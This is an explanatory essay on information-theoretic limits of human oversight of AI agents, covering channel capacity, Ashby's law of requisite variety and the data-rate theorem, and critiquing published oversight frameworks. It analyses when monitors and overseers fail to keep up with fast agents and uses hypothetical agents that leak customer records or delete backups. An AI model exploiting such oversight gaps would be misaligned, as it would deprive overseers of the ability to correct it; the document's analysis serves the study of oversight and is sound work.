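# How slowly can an overseer watch a fast agent? Information-theoretic limits on human oversight of AI

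## The slow overseer and the fast machine

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself, such as editing files, calling other programs, sending messages or moving money. Data & Society (2026) defines human oversight as the work of supervising such agents so that people can recognise and address their failures. Oversight raises questions of authority, skill and law, but also the question of whether enough information about the agent's actions can reach a person early enough to be useful. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system near a desired state, both contain proved limits that bear on this last question. Researchers proved these limits with telephone lines and servomotors in mind, and applying them to AI agents is recent and partly a matter of analogy.

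Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in organisms and machines), raised the problem of overseeing fast machines in *Science* in May 1960, long before today's AI agents. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discussed modest machines, including a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did. But machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so people might not understand how a machine had done its task until long after it had finished, when criticism no longer mattered. Similarly, a driver who sees a wall may still hit it because the car gets there before the driver can brake.

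Wiener also argued that a working off switch is not enough, because the operator must know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal of his body's position. With a machine that handles incoming data faster than its makers can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his last example, which involves nothing fast, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that the difficulty arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. He thought that where nobody can interfere in time, people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the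 one they really want.

*Control Inversion* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, illustrates the same worry with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing firm. Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or nearly seventeen days, and a ten-minute briefing lasts more than eight hours for everyone else. In *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark describes how well-meaning staff find ways to route decisions around the chief executive so that the firm can run in real time.

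This is an analogy, and the factor of 50 is an assumption. Aguirre uses it to combine limited information, unequal speed and diverging goals, which makes it vivid but hard to test, because any one of the three could be causing the problem. The gap in speed may also matter less than it seems. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is, and that a mandatory wait for authorisation most affects a very efficient agent, which has little wasted search time to absorb the delay. If that is right, an agent that thinks fifty times faster than its overseer would not necessarily get fifty times as much important work done.

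### The loop, and four things an overseer may be doing in it

Oversight is a loop in which the agent acts, some trace of the action becomes a report, and the overseer reads the report, decides what to do, and intervenes on the agent or on whatever the agent has changed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes any control loop as a repeated sequence of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and notes that sensing is always partial. A human overseer senses through logs, reports, alerts and requests for approval. These make up the *oversight channel*, which is everything through which an overseer learns what an agent is doing while it acts.

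The loop can fail at any stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what people need if safety depends on their intervening: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. Wiener's driver lacks time, and his ataxia patient lacks information. An overseer may also lack a way to stop the agent, in which case more information would not help. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents whose actions nobody can reverse.

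How much an overseer must learn, and by when, depends on the job. *Steering* means correcting the agent's course while it runs, so the overseer must repeatedly learn how far the agent has strayed and in which direction. *Vetoing* means allowing or refusing a single action before it takes effect. The overseer only has to answer yes or no, and because the action waits for that answer, a slow overseer causes delay rather than harm. *Detecting* means noticing one bad action, or the start of a bad trend, in a stream of ordinary actions soon enough to limit the damage. *Auditing afterwards* means reconstructing what happened from records. An auditor can spend a month on an hour of activity, but can prevent only later failures. If an agent runs without a break and produces ten hours of reading every hour, its auditor also falls nine hours further behind every hour.

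One of these jobs cannot replace another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong argument in one low-level command. An operator who sees every command may still miss the one that matters among hundreds. In practice, one person often has to do all of these jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who must pursue their own goal with the agent while also granting permissions, checking its accuracy, judging the safety of its steps and foreseeing the consequences.

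Many organisations have so far limited the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. A person can read ten steps, but finding out whether a person can follow ten thousand requires measurement and exactly defined terms.

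### Measuring information

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely actions takes three such questions, and therefore three bits.

*Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to learn an uncertain outcome. For an outcome X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If half of an agent's actions are harmful, learning whether the next one is harmful takes one bit. If one in a hundred is harmful, the entropy falls to 0.081 bits, since "harmless" is nearly always the right guess.

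*Mutual information* is the average amount by which observing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If H(X|Y) stands for the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known, the mutual information is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). For example, a monitor might label actions harmful or harmless and be right 90% of the time on both kinds. If half the actions are harmful, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether an action is harmful, and the label removes 0.53 bits of it. If one in a hundred is harmful, the label removes 0.025 of the 0.081 bits of uncertainty, and about eleven of every twelve alarms are false.

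*Channel capacity* is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information with arbitrarily few errors. Shannon proved that it equals the largest mutual information between input and output over all choices of input distribution. A line that flips one binary symbol in ten at random has a capacity of 0.53 bits per symbol, or 1.06 bits per second if it carries two symbols a second. At rates below capacity, making errors very rare generally requires spreading the message over long blocks of symbols, which the receiver has to wait for.

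The *data-processing inequality* limits what an overseer can learn from a report about another report. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so no processing of Y can add information about X. Suppose the 90% monitor passes its labels to a summariser that copies nine in ten of them correctly. If half the actions are harmful, the label carries 0.53 bits about whether an action is harmful, and the summary carries 0.32. The overseer can't recover the difference by reading the summary more carefully, and has to go back to the label or the action. A summary may still be worth having, because a person might read all of it but only a fraction of the log.

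### The capacity claim

The thesis under test, the *capacity claim*, is that an overseer keeps control only if the oversight channel's capacity exceeds the agent's rate of consequential action. A *consequential action* is one whose outcome the overseer would want to prevent, change or know about. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an overseer with ample capacity can still be late, mistaken or powerless.

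The claim compares bits per second with actions per second, so it needs a conversion. If C is the capacity, λ is the number of consequential actions per second and b is the number of bits the overseer must receive about each, the claim becomes C > λb. For example, an agent might decide on 20 card payments a second. If one decision in a hundred is wrong and the overseer needs to know only which ones, b is 0.081 and the channel must carry 1.6 bits per second. If the overseer needs the payee and the amount, at perhaps 50 bits a payment, the channel must carry 1,000 bits per second. The lower figure assumes that whoever compiles the report already knows which decisions are wrong. An overseer who has to judge that personally needs the evidence, which takes many more bits.

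*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) already gives companies advice close to the capacity claim. It says that "Oversight is an engineered channel with measured capacity" and recommends blocking any deployment in which the agents outpace the people supervising them. Its information-theoretic condition is H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O is the oversight system. But every overseer meets this condition, because the right-hand side is the mutual information I(A;O), which can never exceed H(O). Even an overseer who is asleep and always responds in the same way meets it, since H(O) and I(A;O) are then both 0.

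The condition gains some force if we change it slightly and assume that control requires the overseer to be left with at most δ bits of doubt about what the agents did in a given period. Then H(A|O) ≤ δ, so I(A;O) ≥ H(A) − δ. Because no channel delivers more mutual information than its capacity, the capacity over that period must be at least H(A) − δ. This bound follows mathematically from the assumption, but the assumption itself is a modelling choice. It is doubtful for many tasks, because most of what an agent does makes no difference to the overseer.

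Other papers use "capacity" for different quantities. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models the human feedback that trains an AI system as a channel of limited capacity and proves a lower bound on the resulting error. That bound applies to training, before the agent acts. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the capacity is a reviewer's finite attention, which must be divided among all the day's escalations, whether there are five or five hundred. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) distinguishes an information-theoretic capacity from the share of outputs that a reviewer checks. The second also limits oversight, but it isn't measured in bits per second. In one worked example, an agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the outputs he checks, and the target is 80% correct. Checking everything would add 0.45 × 0.65, or about 29 percentage points. The target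 requires 25, so he must check at least about 85% of the outputs. If he caught fewer than 56% of the errors, he would miss the target even if he checked every output.

### Three rates that come apart

People who talk about agents "outrunning" humans tend to conflate the bits an agent emits, the number of consequential actions it takes, and how fast an error grows if nobody corrects it. Three hypothetical agents show how far these quantities can diverge.

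| Agent | Bits emitted | Consequential actions | An uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts a long document for an hour, then sends it | about 600 per second | one per hour | does no harm until the document goes out |
| Approves or declines card payments | at most 20 per second | 20 per second | adds up, payment by payment |
| Changes one network setting a day, which other machines copy | a few per day | one per day | doubles every minute |

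The first agent produces the most output, but one person can oversee it by reading the finished document. *The Supervision Paradox* would limit AI output to what people can process, and calls this the only variable available for bounding expected loss. Such a rule would restrict the document writer first and leave the network agent unaffected. The difficulty of overseeing the payments agent depends on the number of actions, which grows as agents are added; *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation". Fewer consequential actions would relieve it, which is one reason *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* can argue that bounded permissions reduce the burden on supervisors and that effective control does not require approving every action by hand.

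The network agent produces almost no output and acts once a day, but its error has a *doubling time* of one minute. This means an uncorrected deviation doubles in size every minute, so a single misconfigured machine becomes 1,024 within ten minutes. Data & Society warns of this kind of growth when it says that agents act across many systems at once and that small mistakes ripple. Of the three rates, only error growth appears in the data-rate theorem, a result in control theory that, as Rodrick Wallace summarises it, sets a minimum channel capacity for stabilising an inherently unstable system.

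### How much, and how late

Capacity is how much information arrives per second, and delay is how long each piece takes to arrive and have an effect. A lorry full of hard disks has enormous capacity but a delay of days, while a smoke alarm conveys one bit immediately. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory needed only a stock figure, but he got it six months late. A driver going 30 metres per second who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before braking, and sharper eyesight helps only if it lets him see an obstacle sooner.

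The slow chief executive suffers from both reduced capacity and delay. Someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in only five words per minute of company time, and a minute's thought before answering lasts fifty company minutes. Fifty equally slow deputies, each reading a different part of the reports, could together restore the lost reading speed, but they would not shorten the delay, because each would still need fifty company minutes for a minute's thought.

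## The law of requisite variety: how many responses a regulator needs

Besides the capacity claim, which concerns what an overseer must learn, there is an older result about what an overseer must be able to do. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how many different responses a *regulator* needs. A regulator is any person or device whose job is to keep something important steady despite outside disturbances. Several papers from 2026 apply his answer, the *law of requisite variety*, to AI agents.

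### Eight disturbances, two responses

Ashby presented regulation as a game between D, the disturbance, and R, the regulator. D picks a row of a table. R sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. R wants as few different outcomes as possible, ideally only one. In this table D has eight moves and R has two:

| D's move | R plays α | R plays β |
|---|---|---|
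| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |
| 7 | g | h |
| 8 | h | g |

If R always plays α, all eight outcomes occur. If R plays α on odd rows and β on even rows, only a, c, e and g occur. No strategy can leave fewer than four outcomes, because each letter appears only once in a column, so R can get the same letter from at most two of the eight rows. In general, a table like this with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c outcomes.

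*Variety* is Ashby's word for the number of distinct possibilities, which he usually measured by its logarithm. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so the eight disturbances have 3 bits of variety, the two responses have 1 and the four outcomes have 2. The law then becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is a lower bound that a regulator may not reach. If the β column held eight new letters, R would face eight outcomes no matter how he played.

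### What the table has to look like

The floor depends on the rule that no outcome appears twice in a column. Under this rule, if the regulator never changes his response, the outcomes vary as much as the disturbances. In many real situations, though, different disturbances often lead to the same outcome even if nobody reacts. Ashby therefore gave a second version of the law for tables in which each outcome appears up to k times in a column, which lowers the floor by a further log₂ k bits. With eight rows, two responses and k = 4, the floor is zero, so two responses could be enough to hold the outcome constant.

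Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online encyclopedia entry from Principia Cybernetica, calls this passive absorption "buffering". They warn that people often quote a stronger law, in which the regulator needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, and which "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet copes with many kinds of food and poison. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, nevertheless state the stronger version as a theorem, with no condition on the columns. They use it to design agents, so the agent is the regulator and its environment supplies the disturbances.

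The game also lets R see D's move and finish responding before the outcome begins to take shape. Ashby acknowledged that this assumes a regulator much faster than the system it regulates. A human overseeing an AI agent is normally slower than the agent, unless the agent has to wait for permission.

The law is a theorem about how letters can be arranged in a rectangular table, so it "owes nothing to experiment", as Ashby wrote, and a cleverer machine can't refute it. But most of the disagreement about applying the law to AI is about whether such a table describes a particular overseer and agent, which is an empirical question.

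### What a bit of information is worth

Having many responses does not help a regulator who chooses among them badly. If R tosses a coin to decide between α and β, he uses both responses, but all eight outcomes still occur. Ashby also gave a version of the law for entropies, which covers this case. It contains a term that is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, as *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out, so with E for the outcome we can write it as:

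H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

The proof takes three steps. Learning R's move cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R). Once R's move is fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which is the entropy version of the column rule. By definition, H(D|R) equals H(D) − I(D;R). If all eight disturbances are equally likely, H(D) is 3 bits. The coin-tosser's move carries no information about D, so all 3 bits of uncertainty remain. The player who distinguishes odd rows from even ones uses 1 bit and leaves 2.

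Ashby concluded that a regulator's power to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel, which is close to the capacity claim. One of his exercises describes a slow overseer. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. Even with perfect intelligence, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

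Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd extended this reasoning in 2000 to systems that don't satisfy the column rule. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare *open-loop* control, which acts without looking at the system, with *closed-loop* control, which looks first. If X is the initial state of the plant (control theory's word for the system being controlled) and C is the controller's choice of action, then:

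ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

Here ΔH is the amount by which control reduces the plant's entropy. Each bit of information the controller gathers can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the best blind control could.

Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and we want it off. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. If the controller can't see the switch, either choice leaves it on half the time, so none of the uncertainty is removed. A controller that sees the switch can always turn it off, using one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gets 0.53 bits of information and the switch ends up on 10% of the time. This removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty and leaves 0.47.

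If the controller also has a third action that turns the switch off whatever its position, it can remove the whole bit of uncertainty without looking. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative because they send different starting states to the same end state. In Ashby's table, this action would be a column with the same letter in every row. Restoring last night's backup is a similar action for someone overseeing an AI agent. It undoes any damage the agent did to the files that day, even if the operator doesn't know what the damage was. It also undoes the day's good work, so an operator who wants to keep that work still needs information.

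Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* later made explicit that the "best blind control" must be the best over every initial probability distribution, not only the one the controller actually faces. Suppose a plant is equally likely to be in any of four states, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. One action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 where they are. The other sends 3 and 4 to state 1, but moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Used blindly, either action removes half a bit of uncertainty. A controller that learns whether the plant is in the first two states or the last two can reach state 1 every time, removing all 2 bits, so one bit of information improves the result by 1.5 bits. The theorem still holds, because the first action would remove a full bit if the plant were equally likely to be in state 1 or 2. The limit is therefore 2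 bits, one from blind control and one from the information. One bit of information can thus improve an overseer's result by more than one bit when it shows which of several powerful remedies to use.

Entropy doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. If the sensor on the switch is wrong every time, the switch always ends up on instead of off. Its entropy is then zero, which counts as perfect control by this measure. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control takes more than limiting entropy.

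### How the law entered AI oversight

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that an audit at a single moment cannot be the only oversight of a fleet of agents that constantly chooses new paths. It calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

In their CASE framework, Telukunta and colleagues make the stronger claim that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", because a human's variety is fixed while the variety of agents' behaviour grows combinatorially with the number of agents, the tools they can use and their autonomy. They propose multiplying human variety by an engineered gain G, from automated triage, summaries and tiered escalation, until V(human) × G ≥ V(agents) even at peak load. They present this as a test of whether a company's oversight is genuine under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires overseers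 who can interpret what a system does, intervene and override it.

The CASE entropy condition, H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), doesn't support the conclusion, because every overseer meets it, as the previous section showed. For a regulator whose move depends only on the disturbance, Ashby's law can be rearranged into a similar form, H(R) ≥ H(D) − H(E), where H(E) is the uncertainty in the outcome. This sets a minimum for H(R) once somebody decides how much uncertainty in the outcome is tolerable. The CASE condition replaces H(E) with H(A|O), which is whatever the overseer fails to find out, so it rises as oversight gets worse and lowers the requirement on H(O).

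Suppose the agents' behaviour has an entropy of 20 bits an hour, and the overseer's responses have 2 bits, all of which reflect that behaviour. Then H(A|O) is 18, and the condition becomes 2 ≥ 20 − 18. If the company adds agents until their behaviour has 1,000 bits, H(A|O) rises to 998 and the condition is still 2 ≥ 2. The inequality therefore holds however much the agents' variety grows, even though that growth is supposed to make human oversight fail.

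The argument works if we add a limit on the remaining uncertainty, like the δ of the previous section. If the company can tolerate at most 3 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, and the column rule holds, the overseer needs 17 bits an hour for the first fleet and 997 for the second. An overseer with 2 bits would fail in both cases. But if the company could tolerate 18 bits, the same overseer would be enough for the first fleet. Blind precautions such as spending caps and automatic restores lower the requirement further, as Touchette and Lloyd's open-loop term does. So the law can show that a particular overseer is inadequate for a particular task, but not that unaided human oversight fails in general.

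Chin and colleagues apply the law qualitatively, without an inequality to test, and distinguish between kinds of variety. *Intrinsic variety* is what a system can do, and *effective variety* is what it will do. A boiler that could heat a house through a blizzard lacks effective variety if its owner has set it never to run at full power. *Temporal variety* concerns whether a system senses and responds often enough. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year lacks temporal variety.

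According to Chin and colleagues, Ashby's law applies to effective variety. The entropy version of the law leads to the same conclusion, because a regulator's moves cannot carry more information than their own entropy. Suppose a reviewer can approve, edit or refuse a request, or shut the agent down. These four options give 2 bits of intrinsic variety per request. If the reviewer approves 99 requests in 100 and refuses one, the entropy of the responses is only 0.081 bits per request, and the reviewer can remove no more uncertainty than that. The reviewer may still be doing the job well, because if one request in a hundred is bad and the reviewer refuses exactly those, the job requires only 0.081 bits per request. A high approval rate is suspicious only when bad requests are more common than refusals.

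Temporal variety fits the law less well. A thermostat that reads once a year can have exactly the same responses as one that reads every minute, and giving it more would not make it work better. More responses would not help the security guard in one of Chin and colleagues' examples either. He passes an entrance every three minutes, which leaves an intruder two and a half minutes to get in. The guard's problem is how often he looks, which Ashby's table leaves out.

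Chin and colleagues also describe how using AI can reduce an organisation's own variety. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and shrank its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. An organisation that replaces people with agents may lose the staff who could step in when the agents fail.

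### Which behaviour should count

Even with a limit on the residual, the CASE condition would start from the entropy of everything the agents do. Ashby's example of a driver on a winding lane shows why this is the wrong place to start. The driver turns the steering wheel constantly, while the distance between the car and the verge hardly changes. The wheel's movements have high entropy because the driver is doing the job well. If the driver never turned the wheel, its movements would have zero entropy and the car would end up in the ditch. A passenger can therefore judge the driving better from the car's distance to the verge than from the entropy of the wheel's movements.

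Likewise, a competent agent does different things in different circumstances so that the result stays the same. For such cases, *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) counts two states of the environment as one unless they require different responses. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) observes that Ashby's law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and that real applications are valid only if they are counted correctly.

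The choice of what the overseer needs to know can greatly change the requirement. Suppose an agent can complete a task by any of 1,000 equally likely sequences of actions, ten of which send customer records outside the company. Identifying the sequence takes about 10 bits. If the overseer only needs to know whether records leave, the uncertainty is 0.081 bits, less than a hundredth as much. A monitor on outgoing traffic might detect this without anyone having to interpret the rest of the agent's behaviour.

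*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) makes this dependence on the task part of a theorem. It first defines success for a task in which a regulator acting blindly would be right half the time, then uses the error rate ε to derive how much information the regulator needs. The bound uses 1 − h₂(ε), where h₂(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. For an error rate of 10%, this is 0.53 bits, as with the switch. The bound disappears if one response succeeds against every challenge.

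*An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues that limited information can still be useful because not every disturbance needs its own reaction. Ashby's general would need all 10 million bits only if every manoeuvre called for a different order. If he only has to decide which of four roads to defend, 2 bits could be enough, provided somebody has worked out from the manoeuvres which road the enemy will take.

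To count only the differences that matter, somebody must decide in advance which ones those are, and Chin and colleagues caution that the variety a system will face may not be fully known beforehand. An overseer who asks only whether customer records left the company would count a run in which the agent deletes the backups as harmless. The figure of 0.081 bits is low partly because the list of harms is short. Rate-distortion theory, which a later section covers, formally describes how much detail a report can leave out for a given tolerance of error.

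An overseer who watches only outcomes also loses warning time, because they learn about a disturbance after it has begun to do harm. Ashby compared this with a thermostat in a water bath, which cannot detect somebody approaching with a cold flask and reacts only once the water cools. He showed that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less the temperature indicates about what is disturbing it. The thermostat works because water cools gradually, so it can use small errors to prevent large ones. A leak of customer records may give no such warning, since one upload can expose them all. When a faulty setting spreads from machine to machine, the first few failures are a useful warning only if the overseer can act on them faster than the fault spreads.

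## The data-rate theorem: required information depends on how fast errors grow

Ashby's game ends once D and R have each moved. But in a plant that keeps running, any error the regulator leaves in one round carries over into the next, and in some plants it grows. The data-rate theorem gives the rate at which information must reach a controller to stop such an error from growing without limit. The channel's rate must exceed the growth rate of errors, rather than the rate of actions as in the capacity claim.

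### One growing error

Take a plant whose condition is a single number x, its deviation from where we want it to be. At each step the plant multiplies the deviation by a fixed factor a, a disturbance w pushes it a little, and the controller subtracts a correction u:

x(next) = a·x + w − u

The disturbance can take any value in a range of width W. An encoder at the plant measures x exactly and sends the controller R bits per step. The controller, who may be a person or a device, knows a and W and remembers every earlier message, but has no other information about x.

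Suppose the controller knows that x lies somewhere in an interval of length L. With R bits the encoder can point to one of 2^R equal pieces of that interval, which leaves an interval of length L/2^R. The plant then stretches this piece by |a|, and the disturbance adds W. The correction moves the interval back towards zero but doesn't change its length, since the controller knows exactly how large the correction was. The uncertainty before the next message is therefore:

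L(next) = |a|·L/2^R + W

If 2^R is larger than |a|, each message shrinks the interval by more than the plant stretches it, and L settles at W/(1 − |a|/2^R). Otherwise L grows for ever. The condition for keeping it bounded is R > log₂|a|. With a = 2 the threshold is one bit per step:

| Bits per step | Next L | First four values, starting from W | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2L + W | W, 3W, 7W, 15W | grows exponentially |
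| 1 | L + W | W, 2W, 3W, 4W | grows by W at every step |
| 2 | L/2 + W | W, 1.5W, 1.75W, 1.88W | settles at 2W |
| 3 | L/4 + W | W, 1.25W, 1.31W, 1.33W | settles at 4W/3 |

One bit exactly cancels the doubling, but the disturbances still accumulate. A second bit keeps the plant under control with an interval of 2W, and a third only narrows that interval to 4W/3. No number of bits can bring L below W, because the latest disturbance always arrives after the latest message.

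The table relies on the disturbance having a hard limit. If very large disturbances are possible but rare, one of them will eventually push x outside the interval, and a controller that keeps assuming x is inside will never find it again. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) solves this by having the encoder occasionally use a message to report whether x is still inside the interval. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and searches ever larger intervals until the encoder confirms that one of them contains x. With this method, one bit per step is enough for any growth factor of at least 1 but less than 2. In general, the encoder needs ⌊a⌋ + 1 different messages to choose from, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down, so a plant that multiplies errors by 2.5 needs three.

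### Why a cleverer code does not help

The recursion describes one way of dividing up the interval. To show that no other method can beat the threshold, we need an argument that covers every possible code.

One such argument is based on lengths. After n steps the controller has received nR bits, so it can have chosen among at most 2^(nR) sequences of corrections. Each sequence moves all starting points by the same amount, while the plant stretches the distances between them by |a|^n. A single sequence can therefore bring the deviation into a target interval of length D only for starting points within an interval of length D/|a|^n. Together, the sequences cover starting points of total length at most D·(2^R/|a|)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows if R is less than log₂|a|.

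For example, suppose errors quadruple at each step, the encoder sends one bit per step, and the target is as long as the interval of possible starting points. After ten steps there are 1,024 possible bit sequences. Each brings about a millionth of the starting points into the target, so together they cover less than 0.1%. After twenty steps, they cover about one starting point in a million. In the proof by Kostina and colleagues, the encoder and controller fail even though they learn all the disturbances in advance.

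The other argument uses entropy. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, the usual measure is *differential entropy*, which for a number equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length L is log₂L bits. Multiplying the number by a adds log₂|a| bits. A message of R bits removes at most R bits on average, and an independent disturbance cannot lower the entropy. If h is the controller's remaining uncertainty about x, then:

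h(next) ≥ h + log₂|a| − R

If R is below log₂|a|, h rises at every step without limit. The plant then cannot be stable, because a deviation whose mean square stays bounded has bounded entropy. Similarly, under Touchette and Lloyd's inequality, each bit of information could remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind control can remove. Here the plant also creates new uncertainty at every step, so the controller needs a continuing supply of information.

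Both arguments assume that the starting point could be anywhere in a continuous range. Kostina and colleagues give an example where x must start in the Cantor set, which is what remains of an interval after one removes its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for ever. If there are no disturbances, one bit per step tells the controller which of two pieces x is in, and each piece is a third as long as the one before. One bit is then enough for a plant that multiplies errors by 2.9, which would normally need three different messages. The channel can therefore carry less information when the controller already knows more about the possible errors.

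### Several errors at once

Most plants have more than one quantity that can go wrong. In a linear plant, where the next state is a fixed matrix times the present one plus corrections and disturbances, we can usually separate the deviations into directions that each grow or shrink at their own rate. The growth factors are the *eigenvalues* of the matrix, written here as μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Some may be complex numbers, which describe oscillations, and then the magnitude |μ| is the factor that counts. The theorem becomes:

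R > Σ log₂|μᵢ|, summed over the eigenvalues with |μᵢ| ≥ 1

Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, explain the formula by rewriting it as 2^R > Π|μᵢ|. At each step, the plant expands the volume of uncertainty in the unstable directions by a factor of Π|μᵢ|, and the message can divide that volume into 2^R pieces.

Suppose a plant multiplies one error by 8 and another by 2 at every step. The threshold is 3 + 1 = 4 bits per step, and an encoder close to the threshold should devote about three quarters of its bits to the faster-growing error. If a third error halves by itself at every step, the requirement stays at 4 bits. *Ergodicity of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (Garcia, Kawan and Yüksel, 2021) includes an example in which counting the shrinking directions gives the wrong requirement. One error doubles while the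 other halves, so the total volume doesn't change and the calculation gives zero bits. The correct answer is one bit, because shrinkage in one direction doesn't offset growth in another.

The same is true of separate plants with separate channels. Kawan and Delvenne (2014), in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, found that for controllable linear systems each subsystem has its own minimum rate, and spare capacity at one can't make up for a shortage at another. It can when the goal links the subsystems. If two chaotic systems only have to stay close to each other, one can receive no information, provided that the other receives twice as much.

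### One bit per doubling time

Many plants change continuously. An error that grows as e^(αt) has a doubling time of T = ln 2/α, about 0.69/α. The continuous version of the theorem, as Baillieul and Antsaklis (2007), in *Control and Communication Challenges in Networked Real-Time Systems*, state it, is R > log₂e · Σαᵢ, where the sum covers the growth rates of the unstable modes. Since α·log₂e is the same as 1/T, this means:

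R > 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …

Each unstable mode needs more than one bit per doubling time. This *doubling-time rule* is the data-rate theorem in different units and requires no further assumption.

| Doubling time | Minimum rate | Growth in one minute without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 6 bits per hour | 7% |
| One second | 1 bit per second | about 10^18 times |
| Ten milliseconds | 100 bits per second | about 10^1806 times |

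The last two growth figures are hypothetical, since any real plant would break or run out of room long before reaching them. The first row requires just over one bit every ten minutes, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A plant with all three modes would need just over 101 bits per second, nearly all of them for the fastest mode. Slow modes matter when there are many of them. For example, 1,000 independent errors that each double every ten minutes need about 1.7 bits per second in total.

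A stable plant needs no bits to stay bounded, whether it takes one step a day or a million steps a second. If a = 0.5, the recursion without messages is L(next) = L/2 + W, which settles at 2W. Running an unstable plant fifty times faster divides every doubling time by fifty and so multiplies the required rate by fifty, but a stable plant's required rate stays at zero. The network agent from the first section acts only once a day, but its error doubles every minute, so it needs more than 60 bits an hour in this model.

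Some errors neither grow nor shrink on their own but add up over time. A clock that may gain or lose up to a second a day has a = 1 and W = 2 seconds. Since log₂1 is zero, any positive data rate keeps the clock's error bounded, but the bound depends on the rate. With one bit a day the interval settles at 4 seconds, and with one bit every thirty days it settles at 120. Long neglect makes a clock inaccurate, but it can make an unstable plant impossible to recover.

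The theorem concerns an average rate, so it allows an encoder to save up its bits. Baillieul and Antsaklis compare one bit per second with 1,000 bits every 1,000 seconds and warn that an unstable system may be beyond recovery by the time the large message arrives. In the recursion with a = 2 and two bits per step, the interval settles at 2W. Sending twenty bits every ten steps also satisfies the theorem, but the interval just before each message then settles at 1,024W, because earlier disturbances double at every step until the message arrives.

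### Where the theorem came from

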